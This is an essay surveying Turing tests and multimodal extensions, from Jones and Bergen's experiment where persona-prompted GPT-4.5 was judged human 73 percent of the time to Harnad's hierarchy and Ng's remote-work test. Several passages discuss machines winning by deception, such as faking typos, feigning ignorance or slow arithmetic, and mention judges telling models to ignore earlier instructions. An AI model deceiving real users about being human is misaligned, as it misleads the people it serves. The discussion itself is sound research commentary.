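In 2025 the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen reported that a machine had passed a three-party test. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer replication. For the original experiment they recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden person. The judge exchanged messages with the person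 and the machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that the judge could not identify it by its speed.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it some background, including recent news and the instructions that human participants saw. The persona prompt also told it to act like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose these models and this persona after trying seven models and five prompts. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

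The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
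| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% (27 of 125) |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of its games when it used the persona. Without the persona, it won about half as often and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Even with the minimal prompt, both of the newer models won more than 30 percent of their games overall, which is the figure in Turing's forecast. ELIZA, a sixty-year-old program, missed that figure by only seven percentage points, which is a good reason not to use the forecast as a pass mark.

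Most judges used little of the range that Turing valued in text. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, but few did either. A pass in this experiment therefore shows that the models could keep up a short, casual chat, but it is much weaker evidence that they could have answered hard questions in many fields as a person would.

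### Longer games, another language and chatbot judges

Five minutes might be too short for judges to identify the machine. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and 15-minute games, which had nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. It won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 percent, and ELIZA won 17 percent. More time may have helped judges identify ELIZA, which had won 27 percent of its five-minute games with Prolific participants. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5 had, but the model and the time limit both changed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

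All these games were in English, with participants from an American university or an online research panel. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tried a three-party test in Finnish. They expected the model to do worse because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had GPT-5.2 write its own persona prompt, to reduce their influence on its performance. The prompt called for short, casual replies with some hesitation and inconsistency. Thirty-six people completed the test, each acting as a judge in one game and as the hidden person in another. Of their final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided.

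The judges' main mistake was to trust colloquial language. In 23 exchanges they explained their choice by saying that one answer sounded like spoken Finnish and so had to come from a person. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges who relied on what they knew about the strengths and limits of language models did better. In earlier experiments, in which people tried to pass as members of a social group they did not belong to, language had been the most reliable clue. The Finnish judges may have lost partly because their idea of what a machine can write was outdated, which a judge can correct fairly quickly.

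The number and difficulty of the questions probably matter more than the length of the test. Games in the Finnish test lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, while Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations had a median of 22 messages.

Chatbots have proved to be very poor judges. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven of them, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked a hidden partner up to ten questions, then decided whether it was a person or another chatbot. Across 238 tests, the judges identified a chatbot only three times. On average, they gave chatbots an 88 percent probability of being human, and real people 78 percent. The main problem seems to be that they called almost everyone human, which a three-party format would rule out. But they also rated chatbots as more likely to be human than the real people,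 so a better estimate of how many partners were machines would not have made them good judges.

### What a pass shows statistically

Researchers usually say that a machine has passed if judges do not pick the person significantly more often than chance, meaning by a margin that luck alone would rarely produce. Under this rule, a machine can pass just because the experiment included too few games to reveal a real difference.

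Suppose 20 judges play one game each, and each has a 70 percent chance of picking the person. By the usual convention, researchers will conclude that the judges beat chance only if at least 15 of the 20 are right. These judges would reach 15 only 42 percent of the time, so the machine would pass in 58 percent of such experiments. With 200 equally good judges, it would almost never pass.

The Finnish result has this problem. Judges were right in 17 of the 33 games in which they reached a decision, or 52 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 35 to 68 percent. The judges may have been guessing, or they may have been able to identify the machine two times out of three.

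To show that a machine is practically indistinguishable from a person, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide what difference from 50 percent is too small to matter. If they choose ten percentage points, they must then show that the true rate very probably lies between 40 and 60 percent. Even if judges were only guessing, an experiment would need about 210 games to have an 80 percent chance of showing this. This test puts the burden of proof on the people claiming a pass, and a small experiment makes that burden harder to meet.

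Jones and Bergen recognise that a pass under the usual rule depends on finding no difference between the machine and a person. They included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention and that the design could detect a machine. Judges identified ELIZA much more often than chance, so they were not all guessing. However, ELIZA's win rate was 27 points below an even split, and a test that detects a gap that large may still miss a small one. With students as judges, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 49 of 108 games. This is not significantly below half, but it is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 36 to 55 percent. The pass is weak because the students might have been able to pick the person in more than six games out of ten.

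GPT-4.5's result is much stronger. The confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 67 to 78 percent, so the judges clearly did not tend to pick the real person. But a win rate this high is not evidence of equivalence either, because the judges responded to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people and drew the wrong conclusion from it. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 percent of the time. If a machine won every game, anyone who learned that the more convincing partner was always the machine could identify it every time.

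Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in this respect too, and that if two people competed, the one with the livelier manner might also win most of the time. That seems right, but they did not run games between two people, so nobody knows whether 73 percent would be unusual for a person. Their participants also got no feedback after each game, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The win rate measures how well a machine fits what judges currently expect of people and of AI, and those expectations can change.

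### Objections to the test

In his Chinese room argument, Searle claims that a program could give the right answers without understanding them. He starts from the premise that a program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape. A man who knows no Chinese could sit in a room with a rulebook and boxes of Chinese characters, follow such rules by hand, and produce written answers that native speakers find natural. The man would still not understand Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, and concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers.

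The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes might. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system that does. Our intuition that this is implausible may be unreliable, because the rulebook would have to be so vast. Others would connect the program to cameras and limbs so that its symbols relate to real things, and Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test requires human-like perception and action as well as language. Turing had anticipated the general worry, arguing that we can't observe other people's understanding directly and that we credit them with thought because of how they behave.

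The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that passing the test is not enough to make a machine intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers. A test of limited length allows only a finite number of typed conversations, so programmers could in principle write down every one in which one side's replies are all sensible. A machine could store the whole collection, look up whatever the judge had typed so far and print the next line of a conversation that began the same way. It would pass, but all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'.

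An obvious reply to Block is that nobody could build his machine. Jones and Bergen allowed messages of up to 300 characters, or about 50 words. If a judge had even ten plausible choices for each word, there would be 10^50 possible opening messages, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Any machine that fits on the planet and handles unexpected questions must therefore work out at least some of its answers instead of looking them up. Block's argument still holds, because the machine only has to be possible in principle to show that passing the test is different from being intelligent. But the argument does little to weaken the test as evidence, since a pass can be good evidence of intelligence even if some impractically large machine could pass without it. That evidence gets better as the test gets longer and the questions less predictable.

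A more practical objection is that the test rewards deception, since the machine, unlike the person, wins by making the judge believe something false. A machine can improve its chances by hiding its abilities, for example by making typing errors, claiming not to know things or doing arithmetic slowly and badly. Those tactics have little to do with intelligence, and a brilliant machine that did not use them would fail. The sample conversation in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* appears to include one of them. The answer to 34957 plus 70764 comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

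The experiments support this objection. Jones said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that, with the right prompts, models can show the same tone, humour and "fallibility" as people. One of the most reliable reasons for judging someone human was that they did not know something an AI would know. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Jones and Bergen reply that every computer system needs instructions, and that tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same conversation. They have a good case that GPT-4.5 passed fairly. But the persona prompt doubled its win rate without making it any more intelligent, so the win rate can't be a good measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest treating the test as a measure of human-likeness.

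The psychologist Robert French objected in 1990 that the test is too hard. People who live in a human body and culture pick up countless associations without deliberately learning them, and written questions can reveal these. A judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, which most people can rate at once without knowing why. In a later example, French told readers to press their palms together, fold down their middle fingers and try to part each pair of opposite fingers. The ring fingers won't separate. A judge could collect many people's answers to such questions beforehand and compare the machine's with them. French argued that a machine that had not lived a human life would answer differently and so fail, however intelligent it was. He compared this to testing for flight by checking whether something flies exactly like a seagull, a test that an aeroplane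 would fail.

French's argument assumes that a machine can't pick up these associations without a body, and language models have made that assumption doubtful. People write a great deal about their bodies and feelings, and models learn from this writing. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's test. There may still be gaps, though. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. None of these experiments used French's proposed method of trying out questions on many people in advance, so judges who used it might still expose current models. Even then, his main point would stand, because the judges would be detecting that a model had not experienced the world as humans do, which does not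 necessarily mean it lacks intelligence.

### Whether general intelligence needs language

A text-only test assumes that the machine can use language. Some philosophers have thought that anything intelligent must be able to. In 1637 René Descartes wrote that no machine could arrange words to answer everything said to it, and he took animals' lack of speech as a sign that they had no reason. Donald Davidson argued in 1975 that a creature can have a belief only if it understands that the belief could be mistaken, and that it can understand this only if it can interpret what others say.

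Evidence from brain injuries counts against the strongest form of this view. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all ability to speak or understand speech, can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes. But they acquired many of these abilities with the help of language before their injury. Their cases show that an adult can think without words, but not whether anyone could develop general intelligence without ever having learned a language.

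A machine without language could not do most human work, because so much of it consists of reading, writing, explaining and negotiating. An AGI therefore needs language, but this does not imply that all intelligence depends on it. A robot that could cook in any kitchen, repair engines and find its way around an unfamiliar city, but could not read or write, would fail a text-only Turing test at the first question, and the judge would learn nothing about what it could do.

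## Extending the Turing test beyond text

A multimodal generalised Turing test keeps Turing's criterion, that a judge can't tell the machine from a person, and applies it to more than written messages. The phrase has no agreed source. Researchers have given similar names to tests of a robot that lives among people for decades, an artificial animal in a computer simulation, and an android that has to look real while standing still. Anyone who reports that a machine has passed "a multimodal Turing test" therefore has to explain what the machine did.

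### Four kinds of extension

People often conflate four ways of extending the Turing test beyond text. New input channels let the judge send photographs, sound or video as well as words. New output channels require the machine to answer in other ways, such as speaking or drawing. A wider range of tasks requires the machine to do more than converse. It might have to learn a job or manage a budget, though it could do much of this in text. A physical body puts the machine among the objects it has to deal with.

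In a text-only Turing test, a judge might ask how to fillet a fish. Sending a photograph of a ragged fillet and asking what went wrong tests a new input channel, while asking the machine to talk a nervous beginner through the job aloud tests a new output channel. Asking it to manage a fish stall's orders and accounts for a month widens the range of tasks, and asking it to cut up a real mackerel requires it to have a body.

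A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that accepts photographs but answers only in writing might spot every bone left in the fillet, but it could not speak to the beginner. A filleting machine in a factory has a body and cuts fish faster than most people, but it can't look at a photograph or keep accounts.

Unlike extra channels, a body also lets a machine's actions change what it senses next. If the knife slips while a machine is cutting a fish, the fish moves and the machine has to adjust at once, whereas a photograph stays the same whatever the machine says about it. A simulated body provides this feedback too, although the programmers decide how the simulated fish behaves.

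### Harnad's hierarchy

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed the best-known extension of the Turing test beyond text, the Total Turing Test, in *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991). He agreed with Turing that looks are irrelevant but objected that typed messages also hide most of what people can do. To pass his test, a robot must do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from a real person's behavior.

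*Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) makes this test the third of five levels. Harnad wants to know how minds work and whether a machine has one, not to define AGI. He treats the levels as stages in reverse engineering, in which researchers learn how people work by building something that can do what people do.

The lowest level is t1, with a small "t" for "toy". A t1 system reproduces only a part of what people can do, such as playing chess. Harnad put all the research of his time at this level. He thinks success at t1 reveals little about the mind, because there are many more ways to produce one fragment of human behaviour than to produce all of it.

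T2 is Turing's text-only test, which Harnad calls the "pen-pal" version. The machine must be able to do everything a person can do by exchanging words, with any number of correspondents, for a lifetime if necessary. He thinks fooling judges in a single session means nothing scientifically. By his standard, GPT-4.5's wins in five-minute games fall far short of T2.

T3, the Total Turing Test, requires a machine to match people in words and also in recognising, handling and describing things, moving around and dealing with others, again for a lifetime. The shape of its face does not matter, but its facial expressions do, and Harnad thinks blushing and widening pupils arguably count as well.

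At T4, the machine's internal parts must also function like ours, so similarly that surgeons could swap them with human ones, although the materials could be synthetic. At T5, the machine must be indistinguishable from a person in every way that science can detect, which means building it from real biological molecules. At both levels, its behaviour must still be indistinguishable from a person's for a lifetime.

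To choose between the upper levels, Harnad asks you to imagine learning that nine friends you have known for 40 years are all artificial. Three meet only T3, three meet T4 and three meet T5. He asks which of them you could safely deprive of civil rights, and expects the answer "none". He concludes that T3 is the right target, and that facts about the brain matter mainly as clues to building a machine that meets it.

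The example is a persuasive argument against requiring T4 or T5, but it doesn't favour T3 over T2. In a footnote, Harnad admits that most of us would also hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen-pal that turned out to be a computer, partly because a mistake would be so serious. He therefore needs a different argument to show that a text-only test is too weak.

### The argument from symbol grounding

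That argument concerns how words get their meaning, which Harnad calls the symbol grounding problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computer program handles symbols by their shape, following rules that do not depend on what the symbols stand for.
2. More symbols can't supply the missing meaning. If you know no Chinese and have only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, each word you look up leads to other words that you don't understand.
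3. An outside reader can't supply it either, because the meaning would then be in the reader's mind and not in the system.
4. So at least some of the system's symbols must be connected to the things they stand for through the system's own ability to pick those things out.
5. Picking things out requires sensors and some means of acting on the world, which a program alone does not have.
6. A machine that understands its words therefore needs to be able to sense and act. T3 tests for this directly and T2 does not.

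The weakest step is from the fifth point to the full T3. The argument shows at most that a machine needs some contact with the world, while T3 requires everything people can do. A robot that could see and handle things in a kitchen might ground "cup" and "spoon", then learn many other words from definitions. It would still fail T3 if it couldn't swim or ride a bicycle. Harnad demands the full range for a separate reason, which he gave in arguing against toys. He holds that a partial model is more likely to work in the wrong way.

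Harnad also thought it unlikely that any machine could pass T2 without having the abilities that T3 tests, even if nobody checked for them. He knew of no species that has language but can't sense and act, though many sense and act without language. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about the world indefinitely on the basis of "hearsay".

He adds that Searle's Chinese room argument does not work against T3, because a robot has sensors as well as a program. To do everything the robot does, Searle would have to look at the objects in front of it, and then he would really be seeing them.

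### Hauser's reply

In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) argues that Harnad's robotic test, T3, is either unnecessary or invalid as a test of linguistic ability. If, as Harnad predicts, only a machine with human-like senses and movement could pass the text test, then passing it would already show that the machine had them, and nobody would need to test the robot. But if a machine can master language without those abilities, failing a physical test does not show that it lacks language.

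Harnad answered in 2001 that his position is consistent. If his prediction is right, engineers who want to build a perfect pen-pal will have to build most of a robot anyway. A robot also gives a judge more chances to notice something wrong. If his prediction is wrong and a pure program passes T2, he would make an exception and say that the program has no mind, because of Searle's argument.

This answers the charge of incoherence but weakens the case for T3. On the first possibility, T3 reveals only what a long enough conversation would also reveal. It is still more practical, since a robot might fail in an afternoon rather than over a lifetime of letters. On the second possibility, the case for T3 depends on the Chinese room argument, as Hauser suspected.

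Hauser does not think T3 escapes the Chinese room argument either. Some people with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can answer correctly about objects in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. Searle's eyes might serve as the robot's sensors in the same way, without any conscious sight. Hauser concludes that Searle's argument threatens both tests if conscious experience is required and neither if it isn't. Harnad replies that the argument applies only to pure programs, which can run on any suitable hardware, and that a robot with a body is more than a program.

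### Language models and the hierarchy

Harnad (2024) applies his scheme to GPT-4 in *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with the model. He credits it with verbal ability "to an astounding extent" and says that nobody can honestly claim not to be surprised by what it can do. But he concludes that it is ungrounded and does not understand what it writes, because it has no senses or body with which to connect its words to things.

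He suggests that language itself explains part of the model's success. Words can get their meaning indirectly, through descriptions, as long as some other words are grounded directly. Someone who has eaten oranges and lemons can learn roughly what a grapefruit is from one sentence. The people who wrote GPT-4's training text had seen and touched the things they described, and the text preserves many of the resulting patterns. The model can use those patterns without having had the experiences.

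GPT-4 is close to the machine that Harnad could hardly imagine in 1991, one that talks about the world only from hearsay. Its success counts against his prediction, at least for short conversations. Nobody has shown that a language model could keep up a correspondence for decades, so the prediction may still be right about T2 as he defines it. But if models without bodies keep improving at long conversations, he will have to rely more on the claim that they don't understand, which no conversation could settle.

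One of Harnad's examples has also become harder to use. In 2001 he imagined sending the pen-pal a photograph and asking about a blue object in it, a question that a computer without sensors couldn't answer. Many chatbots can now describe photographs. Whether this grounds the word "blue" is debatable, since the model receives numbers from somebody else's camera, although one could argue that the camera serves as its eye. Either way, being able to process photographs doesn't enable a chatbot to pick up the object.

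### Whole populations

In *The Truly Total Turing Test*, the philosopher Paul Schweizer (1998) argues that even T3 is too easy because it tests individual machines in a setting that another kind of mind, ours, has created. He would instead test the artificial kind as a whole.

Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, accepts much of the case for testing a robot rather than a text-only program. People who understand the word "hamburger" can tell one from a taco and can follow spoken directions to a place that sells hamburgers, and a text-only program can do neither. But a robot that can do both still uses a language that humans developed. In Schweizer's test, a community of such machines would have to develop its own language and culture, starting from surroundings like those of our ancestors before they could speak.

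He compares the borrowed language to chess. A program may beat every human player, but people invented chess, the custom of playing games and the program itself. He also imagines an artificial neural network that learns human language well enough to pass T3, although no group of such networks could have invented a language. In his view, its success would depend on abilities that only humans have. Intelligent Martians with their own language would need no further test of this kind, because their species would already have passed.

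Schweizer calls this test "4T". It concerns what a machine's kind can create, unlike Harnad's similarly named T4, which concerns how a machine works inside.

One objection to 4T is that no individual person invented language either. Schweizer gives each of us credit for belonging to a species that did. This makes sense if the question is whether machines have an intelligence independent of ours, but a machine's ancestry seems irrelevant to what it can do now. A robot that translates, teaches and repairs engines as well as people do is equally useful whether or not a population of such robots could have invented language.

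The test would also be very hard to run. Researchers could speed it up by putting the machines in a simulation, but they would have to keep all human language out of the machines' training. This would exclude any model trained on human writing, however capable it was.

### Animals

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola et al., 2022) proposes an "embodied Turing test" that needs no language. An artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

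The artificial animal can be a robot or a simulation. Researchers would compare it with detailed recordings of real animals, starting with simple ones such as worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. They could test different abilities in each species, such as control of movement, memory or social behaviour. Standard versions of these tests would let laboratories compare their progress.

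This proposal adds a way to test machines that have no language, along with a theory about how to build AGI. Zador and colleagues point out that animals have been evolving the ability to move and perceive for over 500 million years, while abstract thought is very recent. They infer that matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be much smaller.

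Progress in AI so far gives some reason to doubt this, because machines have learned to converse and solve difficult mathematical problems without first acquiring the physical skills of a mouse. Evolution had to build language on top of perception and movement, but engineers could start from the huge amount of text people had already written. Zador and colleagues could reply that such systems still lack the flexibility of animals. In 2022 they noted that language models struggled with physical common sense, and that no machine could build a nest or care for young.

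Passing this test would not show that a machine is an AGI, because the test compares the machine with an animal. A perfect artificial beaver would be a remarkable achievement, but it could do almost none of the things that a typical definition of AGI requires.

### Androids

Some tests require a machine to look human, a requirement Turing wanted to avoid. *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper by Strathearn and Ma, describes a test for androids with four levels. The robot must look real when still at the first level, move naturally at the second, and also speak with convincing mouth movements at the third. The fourth level adds artificial intelligence. The test takes 20 minutes, with five minutes each for appearance, movement, voice and intelligence.

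The test's designers are mainly concerned with the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. An eye that moves unnaturally can spoil an otherwise realistic face, and comparing the whole robot with a person may not reveal which part is at fault. The World Economic Forum's *Can machines think?*, by one of the designers, therefore recommends testing each feature separately. It argues that if an eye and a mouth each pass and are designed for the same body, they should also pass together.

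Facial features that are convincing alone may not be convincing together. For example, a smile can look false because the eyes move half a second after the mouth. Strathearn and Ma partly address this problem by including a stage in which two or more groups of features must work together, followed by a stage for the complete robot.

The android test adds appearance, expression and tone of voice, which matter to people who build robots for care homes or films. But a lifelike waxwork could pass the first level, while a machine with every human mental ability and a plain steel body would fail it. The test therefore measures human likeness, and only its last level provides much evidence about general intelligence.

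### Coffee, a degree and a week's work

Other proposals require the machine to do a job well but not to be indistinguishable from a person, so everyone can know that it is a machine. Although people often group these proposals with Turing tests, they don't meet the strict definition. They don't reward a machine for faking typing errors or slow arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the task and decide what counts as success.

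In the coffee test, the machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home, so its developers can't prepare it for one particular kitchen. But the test covers only one task, so a robot trained in thousands of kitchens could pass it and still be unable to change a light bulb.

The robot student test, proposed by Ben Goertzel, covers much more. A robot has to enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. This takes years and involves learning new subjects, so a collection of ready-made skills would not be enough. How far the test goes beyond text depends on the degree. A student could complete an online philosophy course almost entirely in writing, whereas a veterinary student has to handle animals. The test also demands more than an average person can do, since many people would not complete a degree.

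In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test based on remote work. The machine would have no body or webcam, only a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs a work assignment that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the machine might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. It passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person with the same equipment.

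Ng has two main reasons for this design. Companies tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly, so he wants a judge who can choose any task. He also thinks businesses claim to be near AGI by quietly lowering the standard, which misleads students about what to study and executives about what to invest in. He would welcome a contest that every system failed, because it might reduce the hype and make a collapse in investment less likely.

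Running the test over several days is probably the most useful addition, because a machine can't rely on a good first impression if it has to remember on Wednesday what a supervisor told it on Monday. But one assignment can't establish that a machine is generally intelligent. Ng considers a reasonable definition of AGI to be AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and a system could do call-centre work well but fail at bookkeeping. The test would need many assignments from different judges, and a rule for how many the machine may fail.

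The table compares the proposals by what they add to a text-only test.

| Test | Channels | Tasks | Body | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harnad's T3 | All human senses and actions | Everything people can do | Robot | Indistinguishable from people for a lifetime |
| Schweizer's 4T | As in T3 | Creating a language and culture | A community of robots | Comparable with what humanity created |
| Embodied test, Zador and colleagues | An animal's senses and movements | The natural behaviour of one species | Robot or simulation | Indistinguishable from the animal |
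| Android test, Strathearn and Ma | Appearance, movement and voice | Interacting with people | Android | Indistinguishable from a person for 20 minutes |
| Coffee test | Sight, touch and movement | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home | Robot | Success |
| Robot student | Depends on the degree | Several years of study | Robot | A degree |
| Ng's test | Text, speech and a computer screen | Unannounced work over several days | None | As good as a skilled person |

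### Whether AGI needs a body

Ng's test and Harnad's T3 represent opposite sides of a dispute about whether AGI requires physical ability. One side defines AGI by cognition, so a machine that could reason, learn and plan as well as people would qualify even if it never moved anything. Morris and colleagues take roughly this view, treating physical ability as optional. A practical advantage of this view is that a weak motor or a clumsy gripper would not count against a machine's intelligence.

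Others, including Melanie Mitchell, doubt that cognitive and physical intelligence separate so cleanly. Many tasks we call mental, such as judging from a photograph whether a sofa will fit round a bend in the stairs, depend on knowledge of the physical world. If people can judge this partly because they have carried heavy things through narrow spaces, a machine that has only read about furniture may lack something it needs for a cognitive task.

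Someone blind from birth would fail a test that involved describing photographs, and someone paralysed from the neck down would fail the coffee test, but neither is less intelligent for that reason. General intelligence therefore can't require passing a test in every modality, at least if the same rule applies to people and machines.

Harnad had anticipated the example of blind people and answered that researchers should model the normal case first and deal with exceptions afterwards. Hauser replied that there isn't really a normal case, because no individual can do everything people can do, and all of us are poor at smelling compared with dogs. Harnad's advice may be sensible for deciding what to build first, but it doesn't justify using T3 to decide which machines are intelligent, because a machine might be one of the exceptions.

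Hauser suggests treating a pass as strong evidence of a mind and a failure as weak evidence against one, which is how he reads Turing. This fits the case of disability well. A machine that succeeded in every modality would give us more reason to think it intelligent, but we could not dismiss one that failed for lack of eyes or hands. A fair test would compare the machine with a person using the same channels, as Ng's test does by giving both the same computer.

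The example of disability does not show that intelligence is possible without contact with the physical world. A blind person can hear, touch and move, and a paralysed person may see, hear and speak. Harnad doubts that someone could lose every sense and still have a mind. Human evidence for a bodiless AGI would have to come from an intelligent person who had never sensed or moved anything, and no such person is known.

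Disability can also help distinguish needing a body to learn something from needing one to know it. Someone paralysed at 30 still knows how heavy a full kettle feels. Similarly, engineers might train a model on robot data and then run it on a computer with no robot attached. So Mitchell could be right that physical experience contributes to thinking, and Morris and colleagues could still be right to leave the body out of the definition.

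Tests can help to show whether machines can learn enough about the physical world without bodies. Judges could use photographs and videos to ask which shelf will collapse, or how to get a mattress through a door. If models without robotic experience matched people on a wide range of new questions like these, the argument that machines need bodies would become much weaker. If they kept making mistakes that no child would make, Mitchell's doubts would look well founded.

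If AGI is defined by the work it can do, whether it needs a body depends on which work the definition includes. A machine without hands could be as intelligent as any paralysed person and still be unable to mend a roof. If AGI has to be able to do all human jobs, as Nilsson proposed for human-level AI, it needs hands or some other way to handle tools.

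## Experiments with visual, spoken and physical Turing tests

Nobody has run Harnad's Total Turing Test, which would require a robot that can do everything people can and a lifetime of testing. The experiments that go beyond written conversation are much smaller. Judges usually try to tell a machine's work from a person's on a single task, such as producing a photograph, reading a sentence aloud or helping someone at a reception desk for a few minutes.

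### Six tasks and one formula

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, ran one of the broadest of these experiments, with 1,126 human judges and 25,650 trials. They collected answers from people and AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning a picture, naming a word that goes with another word, and chatting by text message. Two of the vision tasks were naming the main colour in a picture and naming three things in it. The third compared people's eye movements as they looked at a picture with eye movements generated by models. Judges then decided whether each answer came from a person or a machine.

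Zhang and colleagues combine the verdicts into a number they call imitation detectability:

D = ½ (p(H|H) + p(M|M))

Here p(H|H) is the probability that a judge says "human" when the answer came from a human, and p(M|M) is the probability that a judge says "machine" when it came from a machine. D is 1 if judges are always right and 0.5 if they are guessing. If half the answers come from machines, D is the share of correct verdicts.

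In the conversation task, judges recognised people 66 percent of the time and machines 47 percent. Zhang and colleagues report the average, ½ (0.66 + 0.47) = 0.565, as 0.57. The same formula gives similar values for the other tasks.

| Task | People recognised as people | Machines recognised as machines | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
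| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

The formula prevents judges from raising D by favouring one answer. A judge who always says "human" recognises all the people and none of the machines, which gives 0.5. But a D of 0.5 has several possible explanations. The machine may imitate people perfectly, the judges may not be trying, or the answers may contain too little information to judge. Someone who learns only that "cat" made an unseen partner think of "dog" has almost nothing to go on, so the low D for word associations is weak evidence that the machines imitated people well.

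The machines' answers did differ from people's in ways that judges missed. Zhang and colleagues trained simple computer programs to sort the answers into human and machine, and these reached a detectability of about 0.8 for captions, objects and eye movements. A program may therefore easily identify a machine that people can't distinguish from a person, although the comparison is a little unfair because the programs learned from labelled examples and the human judges got no feedback.

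Skill at captioning was also a poor guide to how human a system's captions seemed. The captioning model GIT scored higher than another model, BLIP, on standard measures of how closely a machine's captions match ones that people wrote, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for captioning and with only five systems, so it does not establish a general rule. Still, there is good reason to expect such a gap. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a machine that imitates them well will also answer "wolf", but most definitions of AGI would favour a machine that correctly answers "dog".

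### Judges who ask their own questions

The judges in the conversation task read finished conversations on set topics such as sport and films, in which the people had not been trying to expose a machine. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a phone app in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 at the same time, then decided which was which. The judges who used the app were right every time.

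The judges had several advantages. They could compare two answers to the same question, and they could ask about personal matters, which sometimes led the model to reply that it was an AI program. They could also use writing style to tell the two apart. When one judge asked "how are you", the model wrote "I'm doing well, thank you for asking" and the person wrote "Fine, thank you".

The perfect score comes from ten conversations averaging 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them the roles were reversed and the person tried to pass as the machine, so GPT-3.5 tried to pass as human in only seven. Judges who were guessing would get all seven right only once in 128 attempts, so these judges clearly had some ability to tell GPT-3.5 from a person. But seven correct answers out of seven are compatible with a true success rate for the judges as low as 59 percent.

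The models are also old: the finished conversations came mostly from Blenderbot, an early chatbot, and versions of GPT-3, and the app used a GPT-3.5 model from November 2023. Jones and Bergen's judges also asked their own questions, and GPT-4.5 still won most of its games when it used a persona, so asking questions no longer guarantees that a judge will identify the machine. It probably still helps, but most newer tests with images, video and voices don't let judges ask questions.

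### Images and video

Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly identified 76 percent of AI-generated images and 74 percent of photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted 20 images per session and were correct only 54 percent of the time.

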